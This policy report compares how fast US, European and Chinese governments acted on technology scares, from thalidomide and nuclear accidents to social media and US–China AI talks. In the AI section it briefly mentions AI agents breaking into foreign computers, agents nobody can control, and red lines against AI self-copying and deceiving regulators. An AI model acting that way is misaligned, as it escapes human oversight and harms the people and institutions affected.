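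*The Day After* was broadcast in November 1983, after the nuclear freeze campaign had peaked. Surveys found that it changed few viewers' minds about policy. President Reagan saw it before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed", so its most important effect may have been on him. A year later he won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze. Millions of Americans must have favoured the freeze and still voted for Reagan, its best-known opponent.

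In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to eliminate all of both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Protest had helped lead to the treaty, although the campaign had asked for a freeze. Reagan first proposed scrapping American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles in November 1981, after huge demonstrations in Western Europe against new American missiles there. The Soviet Union refused, as some of his officials had expected, but Gorbachev later accepted a version of the offer.

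Historians who give protest less credit point out that NATO deployed its missiles despite the demonstrations, and that the deployment gave the Soviet Union a reason to bargain. Gorbachev also wanted to reduce military spending, and Reagan himself strongly disliked nuclear weapons. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argues that the freeze campaign did push Reagan to start talks on long-range weapons in 1982. On this evidence, protest helped produce proposals and start talks, but Gorbachev's coming to power in 1985 mattered more to whether the two sides agreed.

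### What have the United States and China agreed on AI?

The two governments have agreed to talk, to warn each other about incidents and to keep humans involved in some military decisions. They haven't agreed to limit the development of AI.

| Date | Meeting | Main result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nov 2024 | Biden and Xi | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi, Beijing | Plan for a dialogue between the governments |
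| Sep 2026 | Trump and Xi, Washington | Dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents |
| Nov 2026 | Trump and Xi, Shenzhen | Humans should be involved in major military decisions |

The United States calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House statement that the next exchange would take place by November. Around 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet.

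The account of the Shenzhen agreement comes from Bessent. China's version was more general. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. That week the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Trump said at the regional summit in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

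The incident channel could help if an AI agent in one country broke into computers in the other, because the second government might otherwise mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack. But in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to make major AI companies report serious incidents to them. Congress hasn't yet passed such a requirement, so the channel may depend partly on whether American voters get the domestic law they want. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's results may be close to the most that current relations allow.

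### Did public opinion play a part?

Public opinion probably didn't start the dialogue. Trump and Xi agreed on it in May, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face and well before the largest rise in the share of Americans who called AI a priority. At the time, Bessent said he wanted to stop "non-state actors" from getting powerful models, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported. Anthropic had recently withheld its Mythos model from the public because hackers might exploit it, so officials had a security reason to talk regardless of what voters thought.

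The break-ins seem to have affected the agenda. After the September summit, Bessent said a possible subject was autonomous agents that nobody can control, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The incidents themselves, rather than public reaction to them, could have worried officials. Trump also had a political reason to show progress, since only 31% of adults approved of his handling of AI in the AP-NORC poll and an election was six weeks away. But no participant seems to have said that public opinion influenced the talks.

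Public influence is even less visible in China, where officials have their own reasons to want a dialogue, including better relations with Washington and a larger role in setting international rules.

### Does alarm in one country reach the other?

Alarm about AI seems to spread between the two countries mainly through scientists. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, American and Chinese researchers agreed on "red lines" that AI should not cross, such as copying itself without permission or deceiving regulators. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) describes these meetings alongside the official talks. Contacts continued when relations between the governments were poor. In March 2026, researchers from the U.S.-based Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars in Shanghai to compare rules on frontier AI, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research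 as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*.

These contacts sometimes reach politicians. In April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a public discussion with Yi Zeng and Xue Lan of China's AI safety institute. MIRI quotes Zeng as saying during the discussion that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. Sanders introduced his bill to ban superintelligence five months later, although he may have made up his mind before the discussion.

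Scientists had a similar role in the Cold War. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista found that Soviet scientists who worked with Western colleagues helped persuade Gorbachev to pause nuclear tests in 1985. Ordinary Soviet citizens had much less influence. When a small group in Moscow tried to start an independent peace movement in 1982, the authorities harassed and arrested its members while praising peace marches in the West.

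China's government could likewise welcome American protests against AI while preventing similar ones at home. American opponents of AI limits would then have reason to complain that public pressure restrains only the United States. Critics of the freeze campaign made the same complaint about rivalry with the Soviet Union, yet the 1987 treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy about twice as many missiles as the United States. A government that faces little pressure from its own public can still accept strict limits if its leaders decide they need them.

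## How fast did the United States and Europe respond to earlier technology controversies?

Governments have responded to some technology scares with a binding rule within weeks and left others without one for years, and the amount of harm explains little of the difference. Congress rewrote American drug law less than three months after most people first heard of thalidomide, a drug that had harmed very few Americans. Congress still has not passed a law on how social media companies design their products for children, more than five years after Facebook's own research on teenage girls leaked.

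The first expert warning is harder to date than the event from which the response lag is measured, because people have worried about nearly every technology since its invention. The most useful date is usually that of the first prominent warning about the specific danger.

### Why did Congress act so fast on thalidomide?

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and doctors also recommended it for morning sickness. *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)* dates the first warning to November 1961, when the geneticist Widukind Lenz linked the drug to babies born without arms. By then the drug had harmed about 5,000 children in West Germany and at least 10,000 worldwide, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*.

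Americans largely escaped the birth defects caused by thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve the drug because the evidence of its safety was mostly anecdotal. But the company seeking approval had already given it to 1,200 American doctors, and the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012) links it to 17 babies born with deformities in the United States.

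On 15 July 1962 the *Washington Post* published Morton Mintz's article about Kelsey's refusal. In *Morton Mintz, NF ’64*, Mintz credits the article with making the press and public far more aware of the need for drug regulation. President Kennedy then warned Americans that they might have the drug in their medicine cabinets. Congress unanimously passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments on 2 October, and Kennedy signed them on 10 October, 87 days after the article.

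Congress could move this fast because it already had a bill. Senator Estes Kefauver had held hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about high prices and misleading advertising, but too few senators supported his proposals. *Orphans in the Market* describes how, after the scandal, the FDA drafted new safety provisions for the bill while Congress removed most of the measures meant to increase price competition. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) doubted that Congress would have passed the law without thalidomide. Public alarm therefore seems to have determined when Congress acted, but it didn't get Kefauver the lower prices he originally wanted.

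The law required companies to prove that a drug worked and get the FDA's approval before selling it, instead of waiting for a deadline to expire. According to the FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*, the agency also had to re-examine drugs it had approved for safety alone since 1938. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective.

European countries with far more victims took much longer. Britain set up a voluntary scheme in 1963 but didn't pass its Medicines Act until 1968, and the act took effect only in 1971, according to *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos*. West Germany had passed a weak drug law in 1961, shortly before Lenz's warning. It tightened the law a little in 1964, but didn't make companies prove that new drugs were safe and effective until it passed another law in 1976.

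### What did governments do after nuclear accidents?

In February 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at the company that made Three Mile Island's reactors, warned colleagues that operators might wrongly shut off the emergency cooling, as operators at an Ohio plant had done a few months earlier. The operators at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, made the same mistake during the accident on 28 March 1979.

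The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, could respond without a new law. In early May, about six weeks after the accident, it ordered the owners of similar reactors to keep them shut until they had made changes. That autumn it imposed wider requirements on instruments, staffing and training, and in 1980 it added rules on emergency planning. The NRC would probably have wanted to correct such a dangerous fault even without protests, so public alarm may have affected the scale of the reforms more than the decision to begin them.

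Orders for new American nuclear reactors collapsed long before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, though people often blame the accident for ending the industry's growth. Electricity companies ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, 4 in 1975 and 2 in 1978. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly, interest rates were high and many plants were running far over budget. The accident added to the problems of plants already under construction, because their owners had to redesign them to meet new requirements.

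The Fukushima accident in Japan allows a better comparison because several governments reacted to the same event. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down. The seismologist Yukinobu Okamura had warned Japanese regulators in 2009 that the plant's owner was underestimating tsunamis.

Germany went furthest in response to the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011. Within a week, the authorities ordered the country's seven oldest reactors to shut down for three months. On 26 March, well over 100,000 people demonstrated against nuclear power. A day later, the Greens won enough votes to lead the government of Baden-Württemberg, a state that Chancellor Angela Merkel's party had governed for almost 58 years. On 30 June, parliament voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022, and the law took effect in early August. The last three closed in April 2023, delayed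 by an energy crisis.

The 2011 decision was a smaller change than it looks, because an earlier government had passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, and Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives only in late 2010. Most Germans opposed that extension, and many voters already wanted a phase-out. The accident made the issue salient just before an important state election, which makes this one of the clearer cases of public opinion driving a decision.

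American regulators treated the Fukushima accident as an engineering problem. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission task force reported in July 2011. In February 2012 the commission licensed two new reactors in Georgia over its chairman's objection. In March, a year after the accident, it ordered plants to obtain extra emergency equipment, improve vents on some reactors and install better gauges in fuel pools. In 2019 a majority of the commissioners decided not to require plants to prepare for all the larger floods and earthquakes that new calculations showed were possible.

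China stopped approving new nuclear projects on 16 March 2011, five days after the tsunami, and ordered safety inspections. Around the same time, shoppers emptied stores of iodised salt because of a rumour that it protected against radiation. The government had little time to measure public opinion, and it had its own reason to be alarmed, since China was building more reactors than any other country. Construction of most already approved reactors continued during the halt. In October 2012 the government resumed approvals, with stricter standards and only for sites on the coast.

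### Who led the response to genetic engineering?

Scientists led the response to recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. They raised concerns about their own work in a letter to *Science* in September 1973, before the public had heard of the technique. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments until scientists understood the risks. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most work could resume, with precautions based on how dangerous each experiment seemed.

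On 23 June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, published guidelines based on this approach. Scientists who broke the guidelines could lose their funding, but private companies didn't have to follow them.

On the same day, the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan for a new laboratory for this research. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, distrusted Harvard and wanted to know whether dangerous organisms could escape. The council called for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments and appointed a panel of residents, including a nurse and a heating-oil dealer, to study them. The panel spent months questioning scientists and recommended that the work go ahead with some extra safeguards. In February 1977, less than eight months after the hearing, the council made the safeguards binding on everyone in the city,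 including companies.

Public involvement therefore had a clear effect in Cambridge but came too late to cause the federal guidelines. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978, including one by Senator Edward Kennedy to create a national commission, but none passed. Some universities were interested in a federal law at first because it might have pre-empted stricter local ones. But scientists lobbied against the tougher bills, and new experiments suggested that the weakened bacteria they used were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

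The controversy over genetically modified (GM) crops developed differently in Europe. In the 1980s, ecologists discussed the risk that modified organisms would spread, and from 1990 the European Community required official approval for releasing them. The public took little notice until ships carrying American GM soybeans arrived in the autumn of 1996. In March of that year, the British government had admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from beef, after years of assuring them that it was safe. After this, official assurances about GM food were unlikely to calm the public.

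Austria banned a GM maize variety in February 1997, about three months after the soybeans arrived, and in September the European Union required labels on some foods made from the new soybeans and maize. Consumers and campaigners also pressed supermarkets, many of which removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products. In June 1999 five governments declared they would block new approvals until the Union had better rules on labelling and tracing. No law imposed this moratorium, but the Union approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004. Here the public did drive the policy, since the European Commission had wanted to continue approvals.

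### Why did protecting the ozone layer take longer?

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Newspapers took up the story that September, and many Americans stopped buying aerosols, even though there had been no accident and no identifiable victim. Johnson Wax, a large manufacturer, stopped using CFCs in its aerosols in 1975.

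Federal agencies banned CFCs in most aerosols in March 1978, three and a half years after the story became widely known. Companies could easily use other gases or pump sprays instead. The ban didn't cover refrigerators, air conditioners or foam, for which substitutes were harder to find. Public attention then declined, as both Downs and Wlezien would predict, and growing use of CFCs in other products eventually offset much of the reduction. The European Community did less, deciding in 1980 to cut CFCs in aerosols by 30% and to stop companies from adding production capacity.

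British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica in May 1985. In September 1987, two years and four months later, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had accepted the need for international limits in 1986. American companies feared that without such limits, their government would restrict only them while European rivals kept selling.

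Governments had begun work on an ozone agreement before anyone knew about the "ozone hole." Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, said the hole had little influence on the treaty talks because scientists hadn't yet established its cause. Diplomats and scientists seem to have driven the process at this stage more than public concern did.

The treaty has been successful. Governments later strengthened it to eliminate CFCs almost completely, and scientists projected in 2022 that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition over most of the world by about 2040.

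### Why is there still no federal law on children and social media?

American paediatricians warned in 2011 that social media might contribute to depression in some teenagers. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published internal Facebook research that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had leaked. According to one slide, Instagram, which Facebook owns, made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that the figure referred only to girls who already had such problems.

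Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act five months later. In July 2024 the Senate passed a version by 91 votes to 3, but the House didn't vote on it. On 29 June 2026 the House passed a package called the KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117. The Next Web's *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (2026) describes the vote as the first time the full House had acted on the subject.

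The House and Senate disagree about how much to demand of companies. The Senate bill would create a "duty of care", requiring platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms when they design features. The House bill would instead require reasonable policies and procedures to address specified harms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026). Suppose a feature that keeps loading new videos stops many children from sleeping. Under the Senate bill, a court might ask whether the company should have changed the feature. Under the House bill, the company might have a better defence if it had a sensible policy on compulsive use. In *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act*, Blackburn and Blumenthal (2026) called the House version "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability".

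A Senate committee unanimously approved the stronger version on 5 August (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). On 30 September Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Rand Paul objected. Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open* reports that 45 state and territorial attorneys general urged Congress in November to pass the Senate bill. Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) notes that the dispute coincides with White House efforts to pre-empt some state AI laws, so it could become part of a larger bargain.

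Congress passed no laws about children online in 2026, according to National Law Review's *Making Sense of the Major Changes for Minors Online* (2026). The Take It Down Act and stricter privacy rules for children under 13 became fully enforceable that year, but neither deals with the features questioned in the leaked research.

States have achieved more. In August 2026 Meta, Facebook's parent company, agreed to pay up to about $17 billion and change its products to settle claims by 47 states. It would block notifications to younger users at night and during school hours. The settlement still needs court approval and covers only Facebook and Instagram. According to WVPE's *Supporters push for Michigan bills to restrict 'addictive' social media feeds* (2026), Michigan's Democratic Senate passed broader restrictions in April, but the Republican House hadn't voted on them by mid-October. NetChoice,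 an industry group, has sued to block similar laws in other states, arguing that they violate free speech.

The European Union adopted its Digital Services Act in October 2022, thirteen months after the leak. One of the act's provisions bans platforms from using children's personal data to target advertisements at them. The European Commission had proposed the act in December 2020, so Haugen's disclosures can't have started the process, though she urged the European Parliament to make the law strong.

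### What separated the fast cases from the slow ones?

Visible victims don't fully explain why some governments respond quickly, because they can get politicians' attention without getting them to agree on a rule. In 1962, Congress could hardly ignore the people born without arms because of thalidomide. But West Germany had hundreds of times as many known victims as the United States and took until 1976 to require proof that drugs were safe. In Michigan, Charay Gadd, whose daughter died by suicide after seeing content about self-harm online, is still asking legislators to vote. Governments can also act without victims at home, as Germany did in 2011 when it decided to abandon nuclear power after an accident that injured nobody in Germany.

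Having a bill ready to pass did more to speed up the response. Congress already had Kefauver's bill in 1962, the European Union was already considering the Digital Services Act when Facebook's research leaked, and Germany could return to a policy it had adopted in 2002. The exception is the Kids Online Safety Act, which has not become law even though it has been ready since 2022 and once had the support of 91 senators.

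The ozone case is the best evidence that governments act faster when substitutes are available, because the same chemicals, CFCs, were involved throughout. The United States banned them first in aerosols, where replacements were cheap, and left refrigerators for later. European supermarkets also had a substitute for genetically modified soybeans, since they could buy unmodified ones. Germany is an exception to this pattern. It closed reactors before it had enough renewable electricity to replace them, and had to burn more coal.

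Governments also find it easier to act when companies disagree with each other. DuPont's change of position helped the Montreal talks, and supermarkets had no reason to defend Monsanto, which had developed the GM soybeans. In April 2011 Germany's energy industry association voted for a quick nuclear exit, against the wishes of the reactor operators E.ON and RWE. But the Kids Online Safety Act still hasn't passed, even though Microsoft and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, supported it while Meta resisted.

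An agency that already has the necessary powers can act without new legislation, as the NRC did in 1979. But the NRC had much the same powers in 2011, when it took a year to issue its first orders after an accident in Japan. It apparently considered that accident less urgent because it happened abroad, at a plant in much greater danger from tsunamis than most American plants.

Of the five factors, having a measure already prepared seems to explain fast responses best, especially where few people can block it. Merkel's coalition had a majority in parliament, and the NRC needed only the votes of its own commissioners. The American social media bills must pass two chambers that disagree and then survive court challenges. The 1962 amendments are an exception, since they faced the same two chambers and passed unanimously. Seven controversies are too few to measure the effect of five factors, and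 a sixth factor would probably fit them just as well.

### Which controversies are missing?

These cases are famous partly because governments eventually acted on them, so they probably make governments look more responsive than they are. The early controversy over leaded petrol shows the kind of case this selection can miss. In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey plant that made the additive, and New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol. In January 1926 a federal committee found no good grounds for a general ban, and sales resumed. In 1930 the controversy would have looked like a brief scare that came to nothing. Federal limits on lead in petrol began in the 1970s, and the United States didn't ban it in fuel for ordinary road vehicles until 1996.

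Other scares disappeared because the danger was small or imaginary. In the 1980s many office workers feared that radiation from computer screens caused miscarriages. A large American study published in 1991 found no such effect. San Francisco had passed a law in December 1990 to protect people who worked at screens, though it dealt mostly with eye strain and sore wrists, and a court struck it down about a year later. Hardly anyone now lists computer screens among technology controversies, so people also overlook how fast San Francisco responded.

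A fairer test would start with a list of scares compiled before anyone knew how they would end. The sociologist Allan Mazur did something similar in 2004, when he reviewed about thirty American health warnings from 1948 to 1971 and tried to separate the true ones from the false alarms. Researchers could use the same method to measure how often and how quickly governments acted, whether or not the warnings were right.

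### What does haste cost?

The 1962 drug law has attracted the most thorough criticism. Peltzman found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. He used earlier trends in prescriptions and spending on doctors to estimate that companies would have introduced about 41 a year without the law. He therefore blamed the law for the entire drop, and estimated that patients lost as much as they would have from a 5% to 10% tax on their medicines. But he left out of this calculation drug safety, the public's original concern.

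The law probably wasn't responsible for the entire drop. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had similar companies but looser rules. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the American figure would have fallen as much as Britain's without the law, the law explains the remaining factor of two. Grabowski and colleagues concluded that the law at least doubled the cost of each new drug, but that other causes, such as a shortage of promising ideas, also contributed to the drop.

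Critics add that the law wouldn't have prevented the disaster that inspired it. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, cites two drug researchers who thought thalidomide could still have reached the American market under the new rules. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* explains that the drug doesn't cause birth defects in pregnant rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals, and calls the law "crisis-driven regulatory panic". That seems too harsh for a bill that followed three years of hearings and led the FDA to identify more than a thousand ineffective products. But the law's main requirement, proof that drugs work, had little to do with what had frightened people.

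There is a stronger case that Germany's nuclear exit was an expensive mistake. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2022 that the closures after Fukushima cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because pollution from burning more coal shortened people's lives. They thought politicians could justify this only by greatly overestimating the risk or cost of an accident. The rush also caused legal trouble. German courts ruled that the temporary shutdown of one plant in March 2011 was illegal, partly because officials hadn't given its owner a proper hearing. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion in compensation for the exit.

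The evidence on GM crops also suggests that Europe was too cautious about their safety. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed 25 years of research it had funded and concluded that such crops were not inherently riskier than conventionally bred ones. A World Trade Organization panel had ruled in 2006 that the moratorium caused unjustified delays. But many Europeans also wanted labels so they could choose what to eat, and a finding that the food is safe doesn't make that demand unreasonable.

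A rule can also satisfy the public without removing much of the danger. The 1978 ban on CFCs in aerosols made a real difference, but it did not cover other uses of the chemicals, and voters had little reason to keep complaining once their spray cans were harmless.

Mistakes do less damage when officials can correct them. The NIH could relax its recombinant DNA guidelines without asking Congress, and it began to do so within three years, as scientists learned that most experiments were safer than they had feared. By contrast, Germany couldn't easily reopen a reactor once its owner had started to dismantle it.

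### How do the lags compare?

The table uses the date a government adopted each rule, even if the rule took effect later. Some rows give two dates because the first rule was narrow or temporary.

| Case | First expert warning | Event that aroused the public | First binding rule | Response lag | What the rule achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, United States | Nov 1961 | Newspaper story, Jul 1962 | Drug amendments, Oct 1962 | Under 3 months | Proof that drugs work before sale |
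| Thalidomide, Britain | Nov 1961 | Drug withdrawn, late 1961 | Medicines Act, Oct 1968 | Almost 7 years | Official approval of new drugs from 1971 |
| Three Mile Island, United States | Feb 1978 | Accident, Mar 1979 | NRC orders, May 1979 | About 6 weeks | Changes to similar reactors, then wider reforms |
| Fukushima, Germany | 2009 | Accident, Mar 2011 | Shutdown orders, Mar 2011; exit law, Jul 2011 | Days; under 5 months | Closure of all reactors by 2023 |
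| Fukushima, United States | 2009 | Accident, Mar 2011 | NRC orders, Mar 2012 | 1 year | Extra emergency equipment |
| Fukushima, China | 2009 | Accident, Mar 2011 | Halt to approvals, Mar 2011 | 5 days | 19-month pause and stricter standards |
| Recombinant DNA, federal | Sep 1973 | Cambridge hearing, Jun 1976 | NIH guidelines, Jun 1976 | None (same day) | Precautions in federally funded laboratories |
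| Recombinant DNA, Cambridge | Sep 1973 | Cambridge hearing, Jun 1976 | City ordinance, Feb 1977 | Under 8 months | Precautions in all laboratories in the city |
| GM crops, European Union | 1980s | Soybean imports, autumn 1996 | Labelling rule, Sep 1997 | About 10 months | Labels, then an informal moratorium from 1999 |
| Ozone, United States | Jun 1974 | Press coverage, Sep 1974 | Aerosol ban, Mar 1978 | 3.5 years | End of most CFC aerosols |
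| Ozone, international | Jun 1974 | Ozone hole, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol, Sep 1987 | 2 years 4 months | Near-elimination of CFCs after later changes |
| Social media, United States | 2011 | Facebook leak, Sep 2021 | No federal law on product design by Dec 2026 | Over 5 years so far | – |
| Social media, European Union | 2011 | Facebook leak, Sep 2021 | Digital Services Act, Oct 2022 | 13 months | Ban on targeting advertisements at children |

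## How fast did China respond to earlier public anger over technology?

Chinese officials have stopped unpopular local projects within days of a protest, but national rules have usually taken months or years. The fastest national rule, a limit on children's gaming, came after an article in a state newspaper, with no obvious public outcry. Officials have often restricted or detained the people whose complaints they accepted.

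Stopping one factory doesn't count here as a rule that ends the response lag, because it doesn't apply to anyone else. China's halt to nuclear approvals after Fukushima counts because it applied to the whole country.

### Did an online campaign clean up China's air?

The most dangerous part of smog is PM2.5, particles less than 2.5 micrometres across that can get deep into the lungs. In 2008 the American embassy in Beijing installed a monitor and began posting hourly PM2.5 readings on Twitter. The city's own reports left out PM2.5 and often made the air look much better. In July 2009 a Foreign Ministry official complained that the American figures were causing "confusion" and undesirable "social consequences", according to diplomatic cables described in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Embassy air quality data undercut China's own assessments* (2011).

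Chinese internet users reposted the readings, and by late 2011 many were demanding official ones. That November the property developer Pan Shiyi asked his seven million microblog followers whether China should adopt a stricter standard, according to a press report reproduced in MCLC's *air pollution activists*. NASA Earthdata's *Crazy bad air* reports that within two days a vice-minister conceded that Beijing's measurement system was "limited". On 6 January 2012 the city promised to publish PM2.5 figures. On 29 February the government adopted its first national limit on PM2.5, an annual average of 35 micrograms per cubic metre.

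The environment ministry began revising the air quality standard before the public campaign that appeared to change it in under four months. The revision started in 2008, according to Caixin's *Air Quality Standards Revised Again* (2025). In February 2011 the ministry published a draft pollution index without PM2.5, which environmentalists criticised. On 22 September a ministry official announced that the national standard would include PM2.5, as Hsu reported at the time in *Clearing the haze*. Most of the public campaigning came after that announcement, according to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *State Monopoly of Environmental Quality Monitoring and Reporting* (2012).

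The campaign therefore can't explain why the ministry changed its mind, though the earlier criticism might. Beijing said it had considered the wishes residents expressed on microblogs (Saiget, 2012, *Beijing to issue new smog data after online outcry*), so the campaign probably did affect what the city published and when.

Officials also tried to control who else could publish air-quality readings. In June 2012 a vice-minister told foreign embassies to stop publishing theirs. The commission, a US government body, reports that the ministry was also revising rules on monitoring, and that the draft would require anyone to get approval before publishing air-quality data.

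### Did the air get cleaner?

The air quality standard didn't cover the whole country until 2016. In December 2012 and January 2013, about three weeks of hazardous smog affected up to 600 million people, according to *Taking Action on Air Pollution Control in the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei (BTH) Region*. In September 2013, eight months after the worst of the smog, the State Council issued an action plan that required regional governments to cut PM2.5 by about 25% around Beijing, 20% around Shanghai and 15% in the Pearl River Delta by 2017.

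The government was responding to alarm that it had helped to create by publishing pollution data. Before that, officials and journalists had often called smog "fog", and many people didn't know the difference. Barwick, Li and colleagues found that public awareness of the health risks rose sharply after real-time PM2.5 reporting began in December 2012.

Average PM2.5 across China fell 59%, from 68 micrograms in 2013 to 28 in 2025, according to Caixin's *China Tightens Air Quality Standards for First Time in 14 Years* (2026). In Beijing it fell 70%, from 89.5 to 27. Only 3 of 74 major cities met the new standard in 2013, but 202 cities met it by 2020, according to Caixin's *Why China's Air Quality Standards Are Due for an Update* (2025).

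Official pollution figures may be unreliable. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* compared pollution reports just before and after cities switched to automatic monitoring. Reported levels of PM10, a category that includes larger particles, jumped by 35% and stayed higher, which suggests that local officials had been tampering with the readings. But such tampering would make the early figures too low and hide some of the later improvement.

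Satellite-based estimates also show a large improvement. *China's Air Quality Policies Have Swiftly Reduced Pollution, Improved Life Expectancy*, from EPIC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, estimates that particulate pollution fell 41% between 2013 and 2022. Official figures imply a 57% fall over the same years. The difference may be partly because official monitors are mostly in cities, where the government concentrated its efforts.

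The clean-up didn't reduce every pollutant. Ground-level ozone rose in most cities between 2013 and 2017, according to *Contrasting trends of PM2.5 and surface-ozone concentrations in China*. Particulate pollution was still more than five times the World Health Organization's guideline in 2023, AQLI (2025) reports.

### Why did censors remove a film the environment minister had praised?

*Under the Dome*, by the former state television journalist Chai Jing, appeared online on 28 February 2015. It drew more than 200 million views, but these were clicks, and nobody knows how many people watched to the end (Senses of Cinema, 2015). The new environment minister compared the film to *Silent Spring*, the book that energised the American environmental movement. On 6 March, video sites deleted it on the orders of the Party's central propaganda department, according to Wong (2015).

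The film may have been useful to the minister because it criticised polluters that his ministry had struggled to control. But propaganda officials were worried that hundreds of millions of people were paying attention to something the Party hadn't planned during the week of the legislature's annual session. A leaked instruction, published by China Digital Times (2015), told media not to hype the film on the day it came out, so the later deletion was probably not a sudden change of mind.

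The government kept fighting pollution after the film was deleted. Premier Li Keqiang had declared a "war against pollution" a year earlier, and PM2.5 levels continued to fall. In 2026 the government tightened the annual limit to 25 micrograms per cubic meter, with an interim limit of 30 until the end of the decade. Researchers at Peking University and elsewhere had recommended a limit of 25 two years before. Experts seem to have influenced this change more than public anger did, since the worst smog was long over.

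### What did protesters win in Xiamen and Lianyungang?

In 2007 the port city of Xiamen was building a plant to make paraxylene, a chemical used in polyester. The chemist Zhao Yufen led the opposition, and in March she and more than a hundred other members of a national advisory body asked the government to move the plant. In late May, residents sent each other nearly a million text messages that called the plant an "atomic bomb" and urged people to march on 1 June.

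On 29 May, Xiamen officials were still promising to go ahead with the chemical plant, but they suspended construction the next day, according to Dawn's *Chemical plant suspended after uproar*. A protest march took place anyway. openDemocracy's *Xiamen* says more than 10,000 people took part, while Human Rights in China (2007) says more than 20,000. In December, after an environmental review with public consultation, the provincial Party committee decided to move the plant farther down the coast, to the Gulei peninsula.

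An American consular cable, Scoop's *Anatomy of a Demonstration*, includes two pieces of hearsay that, if true, mean the campaign was less spontaneous than it seemed. A lawyer told American diplomats that a city official with a grudge against her superiors wrote the first text message, and that the authorities detained her before the march. A taxi driver said that a property developer had paid some of the marchers. In July the city prepared a by-law to restrict what residents could post online.

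People near Gulei protested too, starting on 29 February 2008. The authorities responded with armed police and a media blackout, according to another cable, Scoop's *Background of Recent Fujian Chemical Plant Protests*. The plant opened there, so Xiamen's residents had shifted the risk to people with less influence. An explosion in April 2015 forced thousands of people to leave their homes.

Lianyungang, a city north of Shanghai, was a leading candidate for a $15 billion plant to reprocess used nuclear fuel, which China planned to build with the French company Areva. Thousands of people began protesting on 6 August 2016, and four days later the city suspended its work on choosing a site. The same day police banned unauthorised gatherings and told people to disregard "rumour mongering", NS Energy reports. Residents described clashes with police, who denied beating anyone, according to Hong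 Kong Free Press (2016).

Residents had been uneasy for years. In a 2010 survey cited by WISE, an anti-nuclear group, 83.5% of 1,616 local people worried that the city's existing nuclear power station would mishandle its waste. Officials went ahead anyway until people protested in the streets, which suggests that they responded more to the protest than to the worry.

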